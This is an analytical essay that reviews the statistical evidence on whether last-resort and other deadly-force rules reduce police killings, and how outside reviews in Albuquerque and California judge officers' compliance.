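Researchers have not been able to assign deadly-force rules to departments at random. Each study therefore has to estimate what officers would have done under a different rule, and the quality of these estimates varies considerably. A review from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2023) found little evidence about which popular reforms reduce force, and attributed this to inconsistent data and a shortage of research.

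### Comparing departments with different rules

Campaigners have often cited a figure of 25 percent fewer killings in police departments that require officers to exhaust alternatives. *Examining the Role of Use of Force Policies in Ending Police Violence* (Sinyangwe, 2016) produced the figure by comparing killings in 91 of the largest city departments between January 2015 and mid-July 2016. Samuel Sinyangwe co-founded Campaign Zero, which promotes eight restrictions on force, including the requirement to exhaust alternatives, under the name 8 Can't Wait.

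The 25 percent is a raw difference in killings per resident. Sinyangwe adjusted for arrests, income and other differences in a regression, but that regression tested only how many of the eight restrictions a department had. The coefficient was −0.157, with a standard error of 0.074. Since e^−0.157 is about 0.85, each extra restriction was associated with about 15 percent fewer killings, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 26 percent. From this, Sinyangwe predicted that a department with all eight restrictions would kill 72 percent fewer people than a department with none. Using the two ends of the interval instead gives 9 percent and 91 percent. The calculation also assumes that a rule about verbal warnings prevents as many deaths as a rule about last resort.

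So the regression does not estimate the effect of the exhaustion rule separately. Adjusting for income also cannot separate the effect of a policy from the effect of the chief who wrote it. A chief who cares about restraint may write a strict policy and also hire, train and discipline officers differently, and those other choices would then explain some of the difference in killings. Sinyangwe acknowledges that leadership and culture might explain his result.

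*Can 8 Wait?*, a 2022 Florida study, did estimate the effect of the exhaustion rule separately, but the estimate is implausibly large. McCreary, Craig and colleagues read the policies of 65 agencies and found such a rule in 57 of them. They fitted a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, to reports of deaths, serious injuries and police gunfire. Agencies with the rule had 0.39 times as many reports as those without it (a coefficient of −0.93, p < 0.01).

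Only eight agencies lacked the rule, so the comparison depends heavily on them. The median jurisdiction had no reported incidents, while one had 90 in the media databases. A Poisson model assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean. With counts this uneven, that assumption makes chance differences look significant. In the same model, agencies that require a warning before shooting had 2.76 times as many reports. Warnings presumably don't cause shootings, so that result must reflect other differences between agencies, and the result for the exhaustion rule could too.

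McCreary and colleagues also coded policies generously. They give New Port Richey's as an example of an exhaustion rule because it limits officers to "the amount of force objectively reasonable" to control an incident, which is close to the constitutional minimum in Graham. Many of the other duties they found, such as warning people and de-escalating, applied only "when feasible".

Shelfer (2024), in *Examining the Impact of Police Use of Force Policy Characteristics*, did not find the association in a larger sample. Shelfer matched policies to force data from the same year at 114 large city agencies. Agencies with stricter policies did not use less force per 1,000 arrests. They also did not have fewer injuries and deaths, which Shelfer could compare at only 42 agencies. Shelfer warns that the data are too limited to detect small effects, so the results are evidence against reductions as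 large as those Sinyangwe reported, but smaller ones remain possible.

Kelsay, Silver and Butler (2023), in *Reducing Officer-Involved Deaths of Civilians in Urban Areas*, also expected modest gains. From a model of 66 departments, they forecast that additional policies would prevent only about 5 to 10 deaths. Their abstract names several policies that could help, among them chokehold bans and comprehensive reporting, and exhausting alternatives is not one of them. (An undergraduate thesis, Chovatia (2025), in *Action or Distraction?*, nevertheless cites them as finding that it reduced deaths.)

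Steele and Qi (2024), in *The Impact of State Laws on Officer-Involved Deaths (OIDs)*, compared all 50 states from 2013 to 2019 and also found that legal limits on force made a negligible difference to the number of deaths once they allowed for population and violent crime. They relied on other scholars' coding of the statutes, in which only five states require officers to try other reasonable options first. One of the five is California, apparently because of Assembly Bill 392, which took effect in January 2020, after the study period. California also had the highest yearly death count of any state (200 in 2015), so this coding error may have distorted the comparison.

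### The same department before and after

Comparing one department before and after a rule change removes the effect of fixed differences between departments. In August 1972 New York City told its police officers to use every other reasonable means before firing. The same order banned warning shots and most shooting at moving vehicles, and the department set up a board to review every time an officer fired. James Fyfe, a New York police lieutenant who became a criminologist, reported in a 1979 article that the number of officers firing their guns each week fell by about 30 percent. The department changed the wording of the rule and the review process together, so it is hard to know which mattered.

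Officers also changed how they described their shootings. Tennenbaum (1994), in *The Influence of the Garner Decision on Police Use of Deadly Force*, cites Fyfe's finding that the share reported as accidental rose from 4.5 to 9.2 percent after warning shots were banned. An officer who fires a warning shot despite the ban has an obvious reason to report it as an accident.

Tennenbaum's own study covers nearly the whole country and uses an interrupted time series. Tennenbaum counted police killings each month from 1976 to 1988 and modeled how the series behaves when nothing changes, including any trend and any tendency for one high month to follow another. He then added a step, or change in level, at the Garner ruling in March 1985 and tested whether it was larger than chance would produce.

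Tennenbaum estimates that killings by police averaged 29.43 a month before Garner and 24.68 afterwards, a fall of 16 percent. His model assumes that 0.28 of one month's departure from the average carries over to the next. His t-statistic of −3.15 implies a 95 percent interval of roughly 6 to 26 percent for the fall. The monthly average had been almost the same in the late 1970s as in the early 1980s, so the fall was not just the continuation of an earlier decline. Criminal homicides hardly changed, which makes it less likely that killings by police fell only because police faced less violence.

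It is less clear that the ruling itself caused the fall. Killings dropped by 24 percent in the states whose laws Garner made unconstitutional and by 13 percent in the others. This 11-point gap is consistent with the ruling having worked, but it could also be chance, since a rough calculation from Tennenbaum's t-statistics puts its standard error at about 8 points. Also, in a survey of police chiefs in the 96 largest cities, nearly 70 percent said their departments had not needed to revise their policies after Garner.

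Tennenbaum's explanation is that many departments tightened their rules more than the ruling required, partly because they feared lawsuits and riots. Memphis, where the case began, told its officers to use deadly force only as a last resort to protect life. The explanation is plausible, but it would mean that the effect of Garner came partly from stricter department policies and whatever else chiefs did at the time.

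The reasons that police gave for the killings add another complication.

| Recorded reason | Killings a month before Garner | Killings a month after |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect attacked the officer | 10.9 | 11.5 |
| Suspect attacked another officer | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Suspect attacked a civilian | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Suspect was fleeing a crime | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Suspect was committing a crime | 8.8 | 6.3 |
| Suspect resisted arrest | 3.9 | 2.6 |
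| Not enough information | 3.8 | 3.0 |

Killings of fleeing suspects halved, but that decline accounts for less than a fifth of the total fall in killings. The rest may reflect a general increase in caution, or some killings may have been misclassified. After a policy change in Memphis, shootings that police classed as attempts to apprehend a suspect fell by 58.6 percent and the rate of those classed as defending life rose by 91.5 percent, but the total number of shootings did not fall. A department can change how it classifies a death more easily than it can conceal one, so the total is better evidence than the breakdown.

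*Limiting deadly force and police shootings* (White, 2001) found that police shootings in Philadelphia rose substantially after the city repealed its restrictive policy in 1974. They fell again after 1980, when a new policy limited deadly force to the defense of life "when no alternatives exist". This is the closest thing to a direct test of a last-resort clause, and it is more persuasive than a study of a single policy change because a steady trend can't produce a rise and then a fall.

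However, city politics changed at about the same time. Frank Rizzo, a former police commissioner with a reputation for aggressive policing, was mayor from 1972 until January 1980, and the stricter rule was introduced under his successor. Officers may have been responding to the change of mayor as much as to the new rule. Even if the rule caused the decline, it combined a last-resort clause with a requirement that officers shoot only to defend life, and that requirement alone would have ruled out many shootings.

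### Comparing with places that did not change

Comparing cities that adopted a rule with cities that didn't helps to separate the rule's effect from whatever was happening everywhere at the time. The simplest method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the cities that didn't adopt the rule from the change in those that did. If shootings fell by ten in the cities with the new rule and by six in the others, the estimated effect is four fewer shootings. This estimate is valid only if shootings would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the rule.

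Chovatia applied this method to 94 large cities from 2013 to 2023 and, for each of seven policies, compared the cities that adopted it in or after 2020 with those that did not. No policy had a significant effect on its own. Exhaustion rules were especially hard to assess because they appeared in fewer than a third as many yearly observations as chokehold bans or de-escalation rules.

A chokehold ban combined with either a de-escalation rule or comprehensive reporting was associated with fewer shootings. But Chovatia singled out these two pairs after testing five, and did not have exact adoption dates. De-escalation rules without a chokehold ban were associated with more shootings, which is a strange result if the rules themselves are responsible.

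California's AB 392 is a bigger test, since it changed the legal standard for every officer in the state. The difficulty is that no other state is much like California. Synthetic control gets around this by building an artificial comparison out of several states, and Ben-Michael, Doucette and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical methods to estimate the impact of gun policy on gun violence*, show how to use it for state gun laws. For AB 392, the steps are roughly these:

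1. Collect fatal police shootings for California and for other states over several years before 2020.
2. Choose a weight for each of the other states so that their weighted average tracks California as closely as possible over those years. No weight can be negative, and they must add up to one. An invented result might be 50 percent Texas, 30 percent Arizona and 20 percent Nevada.
3. Keep the weights fixed and extend the average past January 2020. The gap between the real California and this synthetic one is the estimated effect.
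4. Repeat the exercise while pretending that each of the other states passed the law. If many of these false effects are as large as California's, the gap is probably chance.

*Did California Act to Save Lives?* (Powell, 2023) used synthetic control and an interrupted time series, and found no evidence that AB 392 reduced fatal shootings. According to the description of the data that Powell released, the time series was a Markov switching model, which assumes that the series moves among a few hidden levels and estimates from the data when it moved. A shift to a lower level soon after the law took effect would have been evidence that the law reduced shootings.

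This is the best test so far of a stricter necessity standard, but the conditions made anything short of a large effect hard to detect. California police kill about 150 people a year, and chance alone would shift that count by about 12 (the square root of 150) from year to year. A 10 percent reduction, or about 15 deaths, would be hard to distinguish from that variation. The pandemic began within three months of the new standard taking effect, and the protests over George Floyd's murder began within five. Thirty states also passed laws on police force in 2020 and 2021, so the comparison states were changing too. If their laws saved lives, the comparison would understate the effect of California's.

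The raw numbers are more favorable to the law than Powell's analysis is. *What Happened after California Changed the Rules* (2024), from the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC), reports that deaths in police encounters fell 21 percent, from 172 in 2017 to 136 in 2023. But police stops and arrests also fell steeply, so one would expect fewer deaths. Nonfatal serious injuries were almost the same at the end of the period (441) as at the start (439).

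### Drone strikes and "near certainty"

In May 2013 President Barack Obama announced stricter conditions for drone strikes outside declared war zones. As in the 2011 Justice Department white paper, the target had to pose an imminent threat and capture had to be infeasible. Officials now also needed near certainty that they had identified the right person and that no civilians would die. The earlier standard, "reasonable certainty", allowed for some civilian deaths.

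*Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021) estimated how this affected civilian deaths in Pakistan, using casualty figures from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British news organization. Its method, regression discontinuity in time, is closely related to the interrupted time series. It fits one line to the months before a cutoff and another to the months after it, then measures the gap between the lines at the cutoff. The paper found a drop of about 12 civilian deaths a month. Average monthly deaths were 11.9 before the cutoff and 1.7 after it.

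The estimate is less certain than those averages suggest. With the 22-month window their procedure selected, the most cautious version of the test gives a p-value of 0.069. With a 48-month window, the estimated drop shrinks to 8.5 deaths a month and the p-value rises to 0.144. They found no clear break in the number of civilians killed in individual strikes.

The date is a more serious problem. Raman and colleagues put the cutoff at July 2011, almost two years before Obama's speech. They had good reason to think officials were applying the standard before it became public, and former officials told them so. But they also searched the casualty data for the sharpest drop. Testing for a drop at a point chosen that way makes the result look stronger than it is. The cutoff also falls close to the May 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden and badly damaged relations between the United States and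 Pakistan.

Even if the policy did save lives, the last-resort condition seems unlikely to have been responsible. If officials had begun capturing people they would previously have killed, or waiting for more urgent threats, the number of strikes should have dropped at the cutoff. Strikes did become less frequent over the years, but Raman and colleagues found no abrupt change at that point. The two certainty requirements are more plausible explanations. Before a strike, analysts could prepare evidence on both by identifying the target and estimating who else was likely to die, and lawyers and commanders could question that evidence.

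### Reporting a pointed gun

Some of the more encouraging results come from a much more modest rule, used in some departments, that requires officers to file a report whenever they point a gun at someone, even if they don't fire. In *Preventing the Use of Deadly Force*, Jennings and Rubado (2017) compared agencies' policies and found significantly lower rates of gun deaths in those with this rule.

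The researchers write on Good Authority, a political science website, that they studied 5,141 fatal shootings from 2000 to 2015 and more than 1,100 departments, about 46 percent of which had the rule. They estimate that at least 40 fewer people would have died over those years if the ten departments with the highest death rates had adopted it. They found no relationship between the rule and the number of officers killed.

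Jennings and Rubado say that this does not prove causation. Departments with the rule may also differ from those without it in other ways. In addition, the policy data come from a 2013 survey, so some departments may have adopted the rule after most of the deaths in the sample. (Norwich, Connecticut, added it around 2009.) Police shootings in Dallas declined gradually after the department there introduced such a rule, which is somewhat better evidence.

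The reporting rule is easier to enforce than an exhaustion clause. If a body camera shows an officer pointing a gun, a supervisor can check whether a report was filed, without having to estimate what would have happened if the officer had kept talking. Officers also point guns far more often than they fire them, and earlier in an encounter, so a department can enforce the rule many times without waiting for someone to die.

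### Why the results disagree

Selection probably explains some of why Sinyangwe found large reductions and Powell found none. The departments in Sinyangwe's sample had mostly chosen their own policies, while the legislature imposed AB 392 on every agency in California, whether or not the agency's leaders agreed with it. Selection can also make a rule look worse than it is. Departments often tighten their rules after a bad year, and the next year is likely to be better regardless. Comparing these departments with calmer ones would make the new rule look harmful, while a before-and-after study would overstate its benefit.

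The effect of a stricter rule is hard to measure where killings are few. If a city's police kill four people a year and a new rule cuts that to three, the totals for the ten years before the change and the ten years after it would be about 40 and 30. The standard error of that difference is the square root of 70, or about 8.4, so a researcher with two decades of data could not confidently tell the improvement from chance. Pooling many cities helps, but only if the rule means much the same thing in each. When coders put a strict exhaustion clause in the same category as a reminder to use reasonable force, they dilute any measured effect of the strict clause.

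Officers and prosecutors may not have acted on the new standard. Voice of San Diego's *Scrutiny of Police Use of Force Law Builds* (2021) quotes an analysis by the news site CalMatters, which found that state-certified training on the standard was not widespread and cited only two cases that prosecutors had recently charged under it. Another California law moved the investigation of some fatal police shootings to the state. CalMatters' *How a George Floyd-inspired California law accidentally weakened police accountability* (2026) reports that the state now takes so long that officers often can't be prosecuted or decertified. If few officers learned the standard and few faced consequences under it, Powell's result is weak evidence about what the wording could do.

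Training can change behavior without any new legal standard. In a trial in Louisville, Kentucky, which Chovatia also cites, police divisions received de-escalation training in random order, and uses of force fell by about 28 percent. The trial measured force of all kinds, and deaths were too rare to support much of a conclusion about them. Still, the result suggests that a clause requiring officers to try alternatives may do little unless they have been taught which ones to try.

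The type of rule probably matters as well. New York banned warning shots, and Garner limited shooting people who run away. Officers could usually tell in advance whether these rules applied. AB 392 mostly tightened a judgment officers already had to make. This difference fits the results fairly well, although Philadelphia's 1980 policy also required a judgment about alternatives, and shootings fell there.

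But the older rules were also introduced when there were more shootings to prevent. In the early 1970s, many departments still allowed officers to shoot unarmed burglars in the back, so almost any serious restriction could save lives. By 2020, departments had long since banned most such shootings, and most of the people police shot dead were armed. To separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the period, researchers would need a large group of departments that recently added an exhaustion clause and changed little else. Most departments that changed their rules after 2020, though, adopted several reforms at once.

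## What reviews of police force find

Death counts can show whether officers kill less often under a stricter rule, but not whether a particular officer broke it. Investigators and prosecutors decide that case by case, and they seldom find a breach. In Albuquerque, New Mexico, an outside team working under a court order found that about 6 percent of the uses of force it examined violated policy. California's justice department had closed 41 investigations of fatal police shootings by June 2026 and had prosecuted no officers. These low figures could mean that officers nearly always follow the rules, that reviewers miss most breaches, or that the rule they apply is very permissive.

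### An outside team in Albuquerque

In April 2014 the US Justice Department reported that Albuquerque officers routinely used excessive force. Between 2010 and October 2014, 23 people died in 37 police shootings there. The city then agreed to reforms that a federal court could enforce, and an independent monitor, James Ginger, began checking its progress. *Report finds lack of oversight for use of force by Albuquerque Police* (Moritz-Rabson, 2016) quotes Ginger's finding that the system for overseeing force "for the most part, has failed". In one case, a supervisor took more than two weeks to file a report after an officer allegedly kneed a suspected car thief in the head and knocked him unconscious. The city attorney replied that Ginger was describing investigations from before the department's new training.

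The problems continued after the training. The department's Internal Affairs Force Division, which investigates officers' use of force, left 667 cases uninvestigated until it was too late to discipline anyone. Dinelli, a local blogger, calls this intentional in *APD External Force Investigation Team Files Third Quarterly Report*, a long digest of the court filings. In February 2021 the city accepted outside investigators to halt a contempt-of-court proceeding over its violations of the settlement. A private contractor ran their team, the External Force Investigation Team (EFIT), which began full operations on 16 July 2021.

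For all but the lowest level of force, the outsiders investigated each case jointly with the department's detectives. They were on call day and night and had to reach the scene within an hour. Investigators had 60 days to finish, and supervisors had another 30 to review the result. A written procedure, the Process Narrative, set out what an investigation had to include, such as a plan that a detective and a supervisor agreed on within three business days. Detectives could conduct interviews unsupervised only after the outsiders judged them ready.

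The team graded each case twice, once on whether the officer's force complied with department policy and once on whether the investigation followed procedure. The second grade is valuable because most agencies publish their investigators' conclusions without any measure of how well they investigated.

| Cases closed | Number | Force out of policy | Investigation failed the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
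| July 2021 to April 2022 | 229 | 21 (9.2%) | 102 (44.5%) |
| After April 2022, by subtraction | 758 | 36 (4.7%) | 57 (7.5%) |
| July 2021 to December 2023 | 987 | 57 (5.8%) | 159 (16.1%) |

The team's final report gives the out-of-policy total as 57 in one place and 55 in another. The table uses 57, which matches the report's rate of about 5.8 percent.

Some of the early failures were clerical, but others could have affected the findings. A month after training the division's supervisors to write investigative plans, the outsiders checked 29 plans. They judged 11 inadequate, and 18 lacked the required weekly meetings or updates. They also learned that some supervisors might be asking detectives to "sit on" finished investigations so that colleagues wouldn't look bad. The division assigned one police shooting to an investigator who had never handled one before. The outsiders were told that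 "she had to learn some time" when they suggested replacing her.

The failure rate then fell from nearly 45 percent to under 8 percent. The outsiders were partly assessing their own work, since they trained the detectives and shared the cases with them. But Ginger saw the same improvement. The Albuquerque Journal reports that his monitoring team credited better force investigations for a crucial part of the city's progress under the settlement. The police later took back control of the investigations, which Ginger had warned would test whether the gains could last without daily supervision.

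The share of force found out of policy also fell, from 9.2 to 4.7 percent, which is harder to interpret. Dinelli (2022) gives a running total of 26 out of 361 cases by August 2022, so the decline had started by then. If sloppy investigations had been hiding many breaches, better ones should have found more. Officers may have become more careful once they knew that outsiders would arrive within the hour. Or most procedural failures may have involved planning and paperwork and had little effect on the verdicts. The mix of cases may also have changed. Chance is a less likely explanation, since the drop is about twice its standard error.

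Few of these cases involved gunfire. Between late April and early August 2022, the department recorded 4 police shootings, 22 uses of a stun gun and 12 of an impact weapon such as a baton. The 5.8 percent figure therefore mostly reflects force other than gunfire, and it is weak evidence of how often officers fired a gun when less force would have worked.

A second outside team reviewed the backlog and found 24 of 515 cases (4.7 percent) out of policy. But among the 69 cases involving intermediate weapons, such as stun guns and batons, it found 15 (22 percent) out of policy. Anyone who saw only the overall rate would have missed this problem. The department could not discipline officers in any of the out-of-policy cases because the deadlines had passed.

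### Why a low rate proves little

An invented example shows how much depends on the reviewers' ability to detect breaches. Suppose a department reviews 1,000 uses of force and finds 49 out of policy, and that its reviewers wrongly find 1 percent of the uses that complied to be out of policy.

If officers in one department committed 100 breaches and reviewers caught 40 percent of them, the reviewers would find 40 breaches and wrongly add 9 of the 900 compliant cases, for a total of 49. If officers in a second department committed about 44 breaches and reviewers caught 90 percent, they would find about 40 and wrongly add about 10 compliant cases, again for a total of roughly 49. The two departments would report about the same number of breaches, although reviewers missed 60 in the first and only about 4 in the second.

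In general, let N be the number of cases, b the number of true breaches, d the share of breaches that reviewers catch and f the share of compliant cases that they wrongly condemn. The expected number of findings, F, is

F = b × d + (N − b) × f

and so

b = (F − N × f) / (d − f).

The department knows N and F. It can't work out b without d and f, and its own findings don't reveal either of them.

The arithmetic also gives a chief who wants good numbers some reason to leave the reviews as they are. If the first department improved its reviews until they caught 90 percent of breaches, and its officers behaved exactly as before, its findings would rise from 49 to 99, and misconduct would appear to have doubled.

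One way to estimate d is to have two reviewers examine the same cases separately. Say the first finds 40 real breaches, the second finds 50, and 20 cases are on both lists. The second reviewer caught half of the breaches that the first one found. If that half is typical, the second reviewer's 50 are about half of all breaches, so there are about 100. (Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, by tagging some fish and seeing how many tags turn up in the next catch.)

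The method assumes that the reviewers miss different cases. If both rely on the officer's written report, a well-written report will mislead both, their lists will overlap too much, and the estimate will be too low. The Albuquerque arrangement can't produce such an estimate, because the outsiders and the detectives investigated together. A better design would give a random sample of cleared cases to someone who sees only the video, the radio traffic and the physical evidence.

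Departments are probably also better at detecting breaches of some parts of their force rules than others. A stun gun electronically records each trigger pull, so a department could catch most breaches of its stun-gun rule but miss many breaches of its last-resort clause. A single detection rate for all uses of force would not show this difference.

### California's 41 closed cases

Since July 2021, California's Assembly Bill 1506 has required the state attorney general to investigate every fatal police shooting of an unarmed person. Legislators wanted to take these cases away from local prosecutors, who rely on police officers as witnesses in their other work. In a June 2026 investigation, CalMatters found that the state had closed 41 cases in five years. It had prosecuted no one and referred no officer for discipline or for decertification, which would stop the officer from working for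 another police agency.

Attorney General Rob Bonta had promised to finish each case within a year, but his office had never done so. Cases took nearly two years and five months on average, and only eight took less than two years. The California Department of Justice's list of completed reviews includes a May 2022 San Francisco shooting in which two men died. The report on it came out in March 2026, more than three years and nine months later.

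After three years, prosecutors can no longer charge most crimes short of murder, including involuntary manslaughter. Decertification has the same limit. CalMatters' main article counts 13 investigations that took three years or longer, while its companion summary, CalMatters (2026), counts eight. By either count, the state closed most of the 41 cases in time to bring charges. Delay can explain why some officers escaped consequences, but not why prosecutors charged nobody in the cases they finished on time.

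Bonta's office attributes the backlog to a lack of money. It asked for $26 million to set up the investigating teams and got about half. It also points out that it closed nine times as many cases in the most recent two and a half years as in the first two and a half.

One of the slowest cases lasted one minute. In February 2023, California Highway Patrol officer Ryan Cates shot David Couch in Redding while responding to a report of a driver brandishing a gun. Dashboard video shows Couch getting out of his car in his mother's driveway, gripping a phone with both hands. He had two knives strapped to his jacket but didn't touch them. He walked toward Cates, who was pointing a gun at him, and the two men argued and then struggled, partly out of the camera's view. According to the state's report, Couch got hold of Cates's stun gun. The recording picked up several clicks and Couch asking "it's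 not working?" About a second later, Cates fired four times.

The audio is good evidence for Cates's claim that Couch was trying to fire a stun gun at him. But Cates also told investigators that he believed Couch was trying to take his handgun, and the camera did not capture that part of the struggle. After 1,199 days, investigators found too little evidence to support a prosecution, and the California Department of Justice (2026) announced on 2 June that criminal charges were not appropriate. That decision may well be right, but it leaves open a question that a last-resort clause would require a reviewer to ask, which is whether Cates, who thought Couch had a gun, could have stayed back and waited for help.

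It is not clear that anyone will decide whether the officer followed his own department's rules. A team from five local agencies began investigating while Couch was in hospital, but it stopped when he died and the state took over. The state says that it considers only whether the officer committed a crime and that local agencies are free to investigate too. But a Redding police captain told CalMatters that his department does not run its own criminal investigation once the state steps in. That leaves a disciplinary review, which the officer's employer can still hold.

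Some reform-minded prosecutors had predicted a different problem, a loss of public pressure on the reviewer. Cristine Soto DeBerry, who set up a unit in the San Francisco district attorney's office to investigate police officers, argues that local prosecutors feel pressure from local protests. A county prosecutor now never has to defend the decision to voters. Independence from the police and exposure to public pressure are both arguably reasons to trust a reviewer, and California gave up some of that exposure to get more independence.

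### Advice without a finding

State investigators can also recommend changes to an agency's policy or training, and these recommendations often provide more information about alternatives to force than the decision on charges does. One example is a shooting at Mount Shasta, in far northern California.

Early on 25 December 2023, an Amtrak crew asked police to deal with a passenger, Nicholas Detweiler Haritoudis, 32, who was behaving erratically. Trains' *Man killed in Coast Starlight shooting was disabled, had mental health issues* (2024) reports that his mother told a newspaper he was disabled and had mental health problems. According to Putman's description of the body-camera video in *BWC*, Officer Jeremiah Capurro boarded the train, found Detweiler apparently asleep, and told him to stand, put his hands up and turn around. Detweiler stood up, but the encounter turned violent, and he punched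 and choked a train worker before Capurro shot him. KQMS's *Amtrak Employee Injured During Officer Involved Shooting On Christmas Morning* reports that Capurro's stray shots also wounded an Amtrak employee.

*Calif. DOJ calls for training, policy changes after fatal 2023 Amtrak OIS* (Roebuck, 2026) reports that the state made six recommendations to the Mount Shasta police, covering tactical planning, stun guns, de-escalation, communication with dispatchers and the safety of bystanders. Most of these concern what officers can do before a shooting becomes necessary. A reviewer who looks only at the last few seconds may see little to criticize, because someone who is choking a bystander is plainly dangerous.

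This supports the suspicion that reviewers notice missed alternatives and turn them into advice, but doesn't prove it. Reviewers can recommend better planning without finding that a better plan would have saved Detweiler, or that Capurro broke a rule by not having one. Investigators also make recommendations that have nothing to do with alternatives. *State A.G. Report Clears LAPD Sergeant in Suspect's Fatal 2024 Shooting* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the state urged Los Angeles police to carry first-aid supplies in every vehicle used in undercover operations. *State AG Clears Santa Ana Police in Fatal Shooting* (2026) reports that the state cleared two officers but suggested that the city review how officers give aid and move people away from the scene of a possible shooting.

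Reviewers have decent reasons to advise rather than blame. A prosecutor is badly placed to rule on department policy. Davis Vanguard's *AB 1506* reports that after Los Angeles County deputies shot Charles Towns in 2023, the state concluded that the evidence didn't prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt but still urged policy changes. Police chiefs may also accept a suggestion more readily than an accusation.

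The drawback is that advice doesn't appear in the statistics. A researcher would learn almost nothing about how often California officers had a workable alternative from the number of prosecutions, which is zero. Counting the reports that recommend different tactics would be more useful, though someone would still have to judge which tactics would have worked in each case.

### Stepping in front of the car

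Reviewing many cases together can reveal patterns that no single case shows. In 2013 the Police Executive Research Forum, a policing research organization, finished a review of 67 shootings by officers of US Customs and Border Protection, the agency that includes the Border Patrol. In many of the cases involving vehicles, the reviewers suspected that the driver was only trying to get away and that agents had deliberately stepped into the car's path, which gave them a justification for firing. The reviewers also criticized agents who stayed within range of people throwing rocks when they could have moved back.

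Taken alone, each of those vehicle files describes an officer with a car coming at him, which meets almost any definition of an imminent threat. Only the repetition across files suggests that the agents partly created the danger themselves. As an earlier section explained, it is unsettled whether that counts against an officer in court. The reviewers worked mainly from case files, which could not confirm their suspicion about the agents' motives. But an investigator can often establish, without knowing what an agent was thinking, where he stood and whether he had room to step aside.

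The agency at first resisted the main recommendation, a ban on shooting at vehicles unless the occupants were trying to kill someone by means other than the vehicle. In March 2014 the head of the Border Patrol told agents not to put themselves in the path of moving vehicles, and the agency published the review that May. Its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, later adopted a department-wide policy that officers should avoid unreasonably putting themselves in positions where deadly force is their only option.

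The issue arose again on 7 January 2026, when Jonathan Ross, an Immigration and Customs Enforcement officer, shot Renée Good in her car on a Minneapolis street. Federal officials said that she had tried to run officers over and that the car had hit Ross. Bystanders' videos show Ross near the front of the car as it began to move, with its wheels turning away from him. He fired three times and was beside the car by the later shots.

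On 24 January federal officers in Minneapolis shot Alex Pretti, a nurse who had been filming them. The Department of Homeland Security said he had approached officers with a handgun and violently resisted when they tried to disarm him. Videos show him holding a phone, and an officer appears to take a gun from his waistband just before the first shot. Customs and Border Protection's preliminary account to Congress a few days later described a struggle and an agent shouting that Pretti had a gun, but did not mention him drawing the gun or reaching for it.

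In those first weeks, the public learned more from bystanders' phone videos than from official inquiries. State investigators said that the FBI had agreed to a joint investigation of Good's death and then shut them out, and that federal officers had kept them away from the scene of Pretti's. The US Justice Department opened a civil rights investigation into Pretti's death but declined to open one into Good's. When the employer of the officer who fired also controls the scene and the physical evidence, an outside reviewer may have to rely on whatever bystanders filmed.

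### Video against a stated threat

On 14 June 2026 police in Senatobia, Mississippi, answered a shoplifting call at a Walmart. Two women left the store and got into a car, one of them carrying her one-year-old son, Kohen Wiley. As they drove off, Sergeant Hunter Foster fired into the car and killed the boy. State investigators said the car had driven toward officers, which Kohen's mother denied. AP News' *Mississippi AG says officer's force was justified during shoplifting call* (2026) reports that in October the state attorney general found the shooting justified.

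Days later, investigators released Foster's body-camera video. Segura and Balko (*Bodycam*, 2026) obtained it through a records request, along with a redacted ten-page report by the Mississippi Bureau of Investigation. By their account, Foster put himself in front of the car and aimed at it, then fired the fatal shot through the passenger-side window as the car moved past him. A pathologist hired by the family had concluded in June that the bullet probably came through a side window, because it entered the boy's right side and exited his left.

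The published report covers the shooting in a single phrase, that an officer "discharged his firearm" after the car "sped toward the officers". Both parts could be accurate even if the car was no longer heading toward Foster when he fired. The wording leaves out the order of events and the positions of the car and officers, which a reviewer needs to decide whether the threat was still imminent.

Foster resigned that week. His lawyer told CNN that the driver was trying to kill five officers and that Foster "had no choice but to discharge his weapon". Part of this last-resort claim should be checkable from where the other officers were when Foster fired. If one of them was in the car's path, Foster may have been defending a colleague even though the car had already passed Foster himself. The attorney general may have relied on such evidence, but the narrative the state released doesn't mention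 any. Segura and Balko also report that the boy's family said investigators never contacted them before clearing the officer.

Foster's shooting will appear as lawful in any count of official findings, whether or not it was. If the journalists are right about the video, the shooting is one of the undetected breaches in the calculation above. The camera recorded the evidence the public needed, but the public saw the footage only after the state had made its decision.

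Something similar happened in St. Louis, where police had said 17-year-old Emeshyon Wilkins pointed a gun at officers. Video released in April 2026 shows an officer shooting him in the back of the head as he runs away, according to WTOP's *Bodycam video contradicts St. Louis police's earlier account in fatal shooting* (2026). The family's lawyer said police fought for more than a year to withhold the video, and that he got it only by suing in federal court.

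These two cases show that an official account can go uncorrected until someone outside the agency sees the recording, but not how often this happens. Reporters write about videos that contradict the police far more than about videos that confirm their account, and families are more likely to sue for footage they expect to help them. A fair estimate would require comparing the video from every shooting, or from a random sample, with what officers said before they watched it.

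### Whether most force is simply lawful

Police unions and many prosecutors say that rates of findings against officers are low because officers mostly use force when the rules allow it. There is evidence for this, some of it from California, where the record looks most damning at first.

Under the state's law, "unarmed" includes people holding imitation weapons. In East Los Angeles in 2024, sheriff's deputies shot Martin Sebastian after he pointed a replica gun at them, according to *California DOJ Declines Charges in 2024 Fatal Shooting by Sheriff's Deputies* (2026). Orozco (2026), in *State investigation rules fatal officer-involved shooting on Central Coast was justified*, describes a man who threatened a Grover Beach officer with a plastic pistol. The man in the Santa Ana case was holding a replica shotgun. An officer who sees a realistic gun pointed at him has good reason to believe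 he is about to die, so a rule based on reasonable belief will usually excuse him. If many of the 41 closed cases were like these, the absence of prosecutions is much less surprising.

Still, officers can have alternatives to lethal force even when a threat is convincing. In Long Beach in 2024, an officer killed 17-year-old Brandon Salgado with one shot during a standoff, after Salgado pointed what looked like a gun. *CA DOJ Releases Report on Fatal Long Beach Police Shooting* (2026) reports that the state found too little evidence to file charges. A standoff usually gives officers some time to take cover, clear the area and talk. It is fair to ask whether they used that time well, even if the shot was a reasonable response to the apparent gun.

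Albuquerque offers better support for the police explanation. The investigators came from outside the department, reached scenes quickly, and worked under a judge who had good reason to want an honest count. They still found that about 94 percent of uses of force were within policy, which is much stronger evidence than a department's own clearance rate would be. But they applied the department's policy as written, and a permissive policy will produce few breaches however honest the reviewers are. If officers must try alternatives only when feasible, an officer who shoots too early but can explain why waiting seemed unsafe has complied.

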